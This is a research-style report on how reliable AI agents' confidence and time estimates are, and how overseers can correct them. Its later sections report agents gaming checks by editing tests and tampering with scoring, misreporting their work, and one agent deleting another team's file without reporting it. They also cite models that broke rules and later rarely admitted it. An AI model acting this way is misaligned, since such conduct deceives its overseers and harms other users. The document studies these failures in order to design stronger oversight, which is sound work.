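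| Reward in training | Prompted to analyse uncertainty | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward mattered much more than the prompt. Accuracy was similar in every case, but AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on unfamiliar questions, so the model got better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones as well as lowering its confidence. Its average calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21.

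The same reward can make a model give up on hard questions. When Xuan and colleagues used it to train three small search agents, calibration error on unfamiliar factual questions fell below 0.06, but accuracy also fell, from 35% to 21% in one agent and from 41% to 24% in another. The $p^2$ term helps explain this, because raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds 0.1 to the ordinary reward but only 0.01 to this one. The reward therefore gives the model little incentive to try when success is unlikely.

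Xuan and colleagues designed a different reward under which any right answer earns more than any wrong one. If its penalties for doubting right answers and trusting wrong ones have the same weight $\beta$, it can be written as

$$R=y+\beta\bigl[y-(q-y)^2\bigr]$$

This is the ordinary reward plus a multiple of Damani and colleagues' reward, so agents again have an incentive to try hard questions. On the unfamiliar factual questions, it cut the three agents' calibration errors from 0.61, 0.44 and 0.29 to 0.19, 0.15 and 0.11. Accuracy stayed within two points of its original level, and AUROC rose by about 0.06 for each agent. The agents also remained better calibrated when they searched the live web.

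After this training, calibration was still worse on harder problems. Xuan and colleagues used the same method on an agent that solved mathematics problems by running code. Its calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the much harder 2024 AIME.

Two further papers address why this kind of training can be difficult. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and they preserve accuracy by separating the two goals. Their claim is compatible with Damani and colleagues' result, which concerns the best possible outcome of training rather than the steps toward it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a narrow range of starting confidence as another obstacle. A model that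 almost always reports 95% confidence rarely reports 30%, so training has few chances to reward it for doing so. Teaching the model to use a wider range before this training improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

### Training on the outcome of a whole task

These rewards all apply to confidence in a finished answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the idea to estimates made during a task. At each step, the agent states its chance of eventual success, and training scores each estimate against the final result. In simulated household chores, this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. AUROC in the first three steps rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format.

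Agents trained this way may partly be learning that long runs tend to fail. In a related experiment on recorded runs, training raised AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and did better than the trained agent in two of the three. After the researchers controlled for these two factors, the trained agent's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, so it had learned more than this pattern.

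### Calibrating from a record of the run

Researchers can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to predict its success. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) recorded the probability an agent's model assigned to each token it wrote throughout a run. They summarised these probabilities in 48 features, such as how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps. They then trained a logistic regression to predict success from these features. The table compares the best version of this regression with the agents' stated confidence.

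| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The reduction in calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam overstates how much the predictions improved. The method's Brier score of 0.09 suggests that the agent succeeded only about 10% of the time, so a predictor could be well calibrated by giving every run about a 10% chance of success. AUROC rose only slightly, which shows that the method did little to improve predictions of which runs would succeed.

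The method also transferred poorly from easier questions to harder ones. A predictor trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.304, three times that of a predictor trained on GPQA. Another, trained on MMLU-Pro, had a calibration error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC there was 0.645, the same as with training on that exam, so it ranked the runs just as well, but its estimates of how many would succeed were far off. In the linear model of the hard-easy effect, this is an error in the level of confidence, and a few results from the new task would correct much of it.

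Training on a wider mixture of tasks slightly improved calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained one predictor on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA, though its AUROC was lower (0.647 compared with 0.686).

A model's internal activity seems to contain more information than its token probabilities do. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested Zhang and colleagues' method on three small coding models doing command-line, database and Python tasks. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. A simple classifier that used each model's internal activity as it chose its actions did better in eight of the nine model-task combinations, with scores of up to 0.84. Each predictor was trained and tested on the same kind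 of task, so these results don't show whether the advantage would hold on a different kind.

Less work of this kind addresses time and cost. *TokenCast* (2026) trains separate programs on completed runs to forecast how many more tokens an agent will use, and updates the forecast as the agent works. Records of past runs could correct time forecasts in the same way, since they show how fast the agent works.

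## What overseers can infer from an agent's self-report

A company that runs hundreds of agents can't have a person check everything they produce. It could use the agents' estimates to decide which results a person reviews, which runs to stop early, when an agent should ask for help, and how much time and money to allow. These decisions depend on different properties of the estimates, so the estimates can be good enough for one decision and misleading for another.

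### Which errors matter for which decision

The simplest way to save reviewers' time is to accept the results an agent is confident about and have people review the rest. This lets through bad results that the agent rates highly, which are common. Across the models and methods in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 62% of the estimated chances of success on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those on successful tasks were below 30%. A stricter cut-off helps only if good results tend to get higher ratings than bad ones.

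An overseer deciding whether to stop a run should weigh the remaining cost against the expected value of success. If finishing will cost another $5 and a success is worth $20, the run is worth continuing as long as its chance of success is above 25%. An agent that estimates 90% when the true chance is 70% doesn't change that decision, but one that estimates 15% when the true chance is 40% would lead the overseer to stop a run worth continuing. Claude Opus 4.5's late mid-task estimates were about as low on runs that went on to succeed as on runs that failed, so applying this rule to its estimates would probably have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

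An overconfident agent asks for help too rarely, and an underconfident one interrupts people over work it could have done alone. Whether an agent should ask also depends on how much help would improve its chance of success. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finishing either of two tasks by itself, and a colleague's answer would raise the chance to 70% on the first and 25% on the second. Only the first request is likely to be worth the colleague's time, and an overseer can't tell which task that is from the agent's estimate of its unaided success.

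An overseer setting deadlines can correct a consistent bias in an agent's forecasts once someone has measured it, but can allow for the remaining scatter only by setting longer deadlines. After such a correction, the newest agents in *AgentTime* would still typically miss by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a deadline that the agent will meet nine times in ten has to be about 4.4 times the corrected forecast. For a 15-minute forecast, that is more than an hour, and a stuck agent could waste most of it before anyone noticed.

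Budgeting for many tasks together is easier because some of the forecast errors cancel. They don't cancel completely, since a task forecast to take 15 minutes can overrun by hours but can't finish more than 15 minutes early. Under the same assumption, the actual total would be nearly twice the sum of the corrected forecasts. Agents also tend to underestimate the tokens they need, so a token budget set directly from an agent's forecast will often end the run before the work is done.

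### A review example

Suppose an agent hands in 100 results, of which 30 are good. It reports a chance of success of "at least 80%" for 27 of the good results and 42 of the bad ones. A manager who accepts those 69 results without reading them accepts 42 bad ones. Only about 39% of the results the agent rated "at least 80%" are good.

An overseer with a record of past outcomes can correct for this by treating a report of "at least 80%" as a 39% chance of success. Whether to accept the results then depends on the relative size of gains and losses. If a bad result loses half as much as a good one gains, accepting the results yields a gain on average whenever the chance of a good result is above one third. At 39%, the overseer gains 27 units from the good results and loses 21 on the bad ones, for a net gain of 6.

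Now the company gives the agent harder work, and only 10 results in 100 are good. The agent still says "at least 80%" on 90% of its good results and 60% of its bad ones:

| | Original work | Harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Good results in 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Good results rated at least 80% | 27 | 9 |
| Bad results rated at least 80% | 42 | 54 |
| Share of highly rated results that are good | 39% | 14% |
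| Share of the other results that are good | 10% | 3% |
| Profit from accepting the highly rated results | 6 | −18 |

The old correction is now wrong. A manager who still reads the statement as a 39% chance of a good result expects about 25 good results among the 63 but gets 9. The agent still distinguishes good work from bad as well as before. With only two rating levels, its AUROC is 0.65 on both kinds of work.

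Bayes' theorem explains why. Let $\pi$ be the share of all results that are good, $h$ the share of good results with a high rating (the hit rate), and $f$ the share of bad results with a high rating (the false-alarm rate). Then

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{high rating})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{high rating})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{h}{f}$$

Here $h/f$ is $0.9/0.6=1.5$, so a high rating multiplies the odds that a result is good by 1.5. This raises the chance from 30% to 39% on the original work and from 10% to 14% on the harder work. The rating is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the harder work starts with a lower chance of a good result.

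The overseer can't easily detect the drop in successes from the ratings alone, because the number of high ratings fell only from 69 to 63 while the number of successes fell by two thirds. In principle, the overseer can calculate the success rate $\pi$ from the share of high ratings, which is $f+\pi(h-f)$. But with these values, an error of 1 percentage point in that share becomes an error of more than 3 points in $\pi$, so estimating $\pi$ with a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 4,000 results.

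### Refitting the correction

A correction therefore applies only to one model at one level of task difficulty. If a new model gets 60 of the 100 original tasks right, and its hit and false-alarm rates are unchanged, it will succeed on 69% of the tasks where it reports "at least 80%". A manager who still reads that report as 39% will have people check a lot of good work. If the new model is also given harder tasks, as new models often are, the correct figure could rise or fall.

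The example makes the overseer's inference easier by holding $h$ and $f$ fixed. On harder tasks, failures may be subtler, which would raise the false-alarm rate. The agent may instead recognise that the tasks are harder and lower its ratings, which would reduce both rates. The linear model of confidence represents this lowering as responsiveness above zero.

An overseer who has reason to think $h/f$ is stable can take a partial shortcut by checking a random sample of the new results, estimating $\pi$, and applying the formula. If 5 of 50 sampled results are good, the 95% interval for $\pi$ runs from about 4% to 21%, so a report of "at least 80%" corresponds to a 6% to 29% chance that the result is good. This range is wide, but it excludes the old figure of 39%. Finding two good results in a sample of 20 would not be enough to exclude it.

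The sample a manager reviews has to include results that the agent rated low. A manager who reviews only highly rated results will miss the good ones among the rest, and so can't estimate the hit rate (the share of good results that the agent rated highly) or notice when it changes. The manager should also choose the sample before looking at the ratings, or at least know each result's chance of being selected.

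### Where outcomes are scarce

Refitting requires outcomes, which are hardest to get for the work where an overseer most needs them. METR enlarged its time-horizon task set in January 2026, but only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. If an agent said "at least 80%" on 20 of those and succeeded on eight, its estimated success rate when it says this would be 40%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 61%. METR normally runs each agent six times per task, but repeated runs mostly show how the agent does on those same tasks and are much less informative about new ones.

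By May 2026, METR was warning that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to build. A forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, says that researchers spent several person-years timing people on two of the task collections METR uses, without finishing. It predicts that the difficulty will grow exponentially with task length, and notes that most work that takes a person 16 hours or more isn't self-contained. An overseer who only wants to correct an agent's success estimates doesn't need human times, but still has to check whether each result is good and find another way to group tasks by difficulty.

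Some results cannot be scored automatically. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that AI models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Scoring like this takes expert time, and without any useful designs, the scores could not show how often the models would rate a useful one highly.

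Other outcomes arrive too late to help the overseer correct for errors in the agent's self-reports. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and by then the company may have replaced the agent that chose it.

Fitting the correction on easier work and extending it to harder work can go wrong, as the review example shows. Zhang and colleagues' predictor of agents' success had this problem on a much harder exam, where it could still rank runs but badly misjudged how many would succeed. An overseer who can fit the correction only on easier work can reasonably use self-reports to decide what to look at first, but shouldn't treat any percentage as a chance of success.

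### Honest error, misreporting and cheating

All of this assumes that the agent's estimates are honest. Suppose an agent says it is 90% sure that a bug fix works, but the fix is bad. That is an honest error if the agent ran every test it could find and missed a case nobody had tested, but the agent misreported its work if it saw a test fail and left that out of its report. An agent might also cheat, for example by editing the project's tests until they pass. It could then predict quite accurately that the tests would pass, so cheating can improve a calibration score while making the work worse.

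An overseer can often tell an honest error from a misreport by comparing the report with the record of the run. If an agent says it read every file but the transcript shows that it skipped one, that is a misreport. The comparison doesn't establish intent, since a careless summary can leave out the same fact as a deliberately misleading one. It does help the overseer choose a remedy, because better calibration can reduce honest errors, while a misreport calls for a check of the specific claim.

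Cheating also corrupts the data that overseers use to correct an agent's self-reports. In the review example, suppose the manager learns outcomes from an automatic test, and 10 of the 42 highly rated bad results pass it by cheating. The manager's records then show 37 passes among 69 results, so a rating of "at least 80%" appears to correspond to a 54% success rate instead of 39%. A manager who accepts work with a success rate above 50% would start accepting this agent's work because it cheats.

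How often agents cheat varies widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

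An agent that never cheats can still be badly overconfident, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that its self-predictions are accurate. The rates are more useful for judging how far an overseer can trust automatic scores. A record of passed tests is nearly free of cheating for a model that cheats in about 1% of runs, but it is of little use for one that cheats in more than half until someone has checked the runs. The rates could be quite different on tasks unlike Gray Swan's scenarios.

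Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits on what they could do. All five broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). CyberScoop quotes the institute as also finding that the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their written thoughts, so reading those thoughts would have missed some of it.

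Incentives can also make a correction stop working. If a company accepts only results with high ratings, and trains its agents on which results it accepted, the agents have a reason to rate everything highly. The hit rate and false-alarm rate would then both approach 100%, $h/f$ would fall to 1, and a high rating would no longer be evidence of success. Calibration rewards like Damani and colleagues' avoid this, but they also require someone to score the answers correctly. Even honest, accurate self-prediction carries a risk, because it would also help an agent with bad aims.

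### Checks that don't rely on the agent's word

Hidden tests are the most direct alternative, because they measure the result itself. Suppose a hidden test passes every good result and one in ten bad results. Among the 69 highly rated results in the original example, it would pass all 27 good ones and about four bad ones, so 87% of those it passed would be good, a share that no correction of the agent's ratings could achieve.

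But someone has to write the tests, and agents can pass them without doing the task properly. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a project to use. Agents may also find ways around a test. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalises the scores. AISI, the UK institute, reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results about models' capabilities. It warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or try harder to hide it.

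A second model can review work that has no test, but the models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment judged finished code barely better than chance. Suppose such a reviewer approves 80% of good results and 74% of bad ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, its approval would raise the chance that a highly rated result is good from 39% to about 41%. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may well make the same mistakes, in which case its approval would add almost no evidence.

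Telling model reviewers to search for bugs helps somewhat. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the share of failed fixes that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%, partly because the instruction lowered every estimate. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also reduced calibration error, though by less, from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. It's unclear how well model reviewers will handle work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's recent tests.

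The best check on what an agent says about its running time is a clock it can't alter. The harness can record when a run starts and ends, so overseers don't need to ask the agent how long it took. The harness can also stop the run at a deadline, even if the agent isn't tracking time. Overseers can use logs of past runs to forecast running time without relying on the agent. If similar tasks have taken between 5 and 20 minutes, an agent's forecast of two hours is probably wrong. But a clock can't show how much work remains, or whether an agent still running after 40 minutes is making progress or just waiting.

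Estimates read from a model's internal activity don't depend on what the agent says, and they worked fairly well in the small coding models that Mammen and colleagues tested. But overseers need access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. They also need past successes and failures to train the classifier that reads the activity, so the same shortage of outcomes on hard tasks limits this method too. Each new model also needs a new classifier.

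### Self-reports as one signal among several

Self-reports are worth keeping because none of the alternatives covers everything. An agent can give an estimate at any point in a task, for a few extra tokens, and on work that has no tests. Even a weak estimate can help reviewers use their time better. In the original example, a person with time to check 40 results would find 12 good ones by choosing at random and about 16 by choosing among the highly rated results. On the harder work, they would find four by choosing at random and between five and six by choosing among the highly rated results.

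Self-reports can also improve on a much stronger check, the hidden test. The test alone would pass 37 of the original 100 results, and 30 of those (81%) are good. Accepting only results that pass the test and have a high rating raises the share of good results to 87%. On the harder work, the same rule raises it from 53% to about 63%. These figures assume that highly rated bad results are no more likely to pass the test than other bad results. This assumption would be false if the agent cheated, because cheating could lead to both a pass and a high rating.

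If the manager requires both a passed test and a high rating, they reject three good results on the original work because the agent rated them low. A person can recover these by reviewing the results that passed the test despite a low rating. There would be about six of those in the 100, roughly half of them good, and reviewing them takes far less time than reading all 31 results with low ratings. The manager should still have someone check a few of the other results at random, including some that passed the test with a high rating, since successful cheating would be among those.
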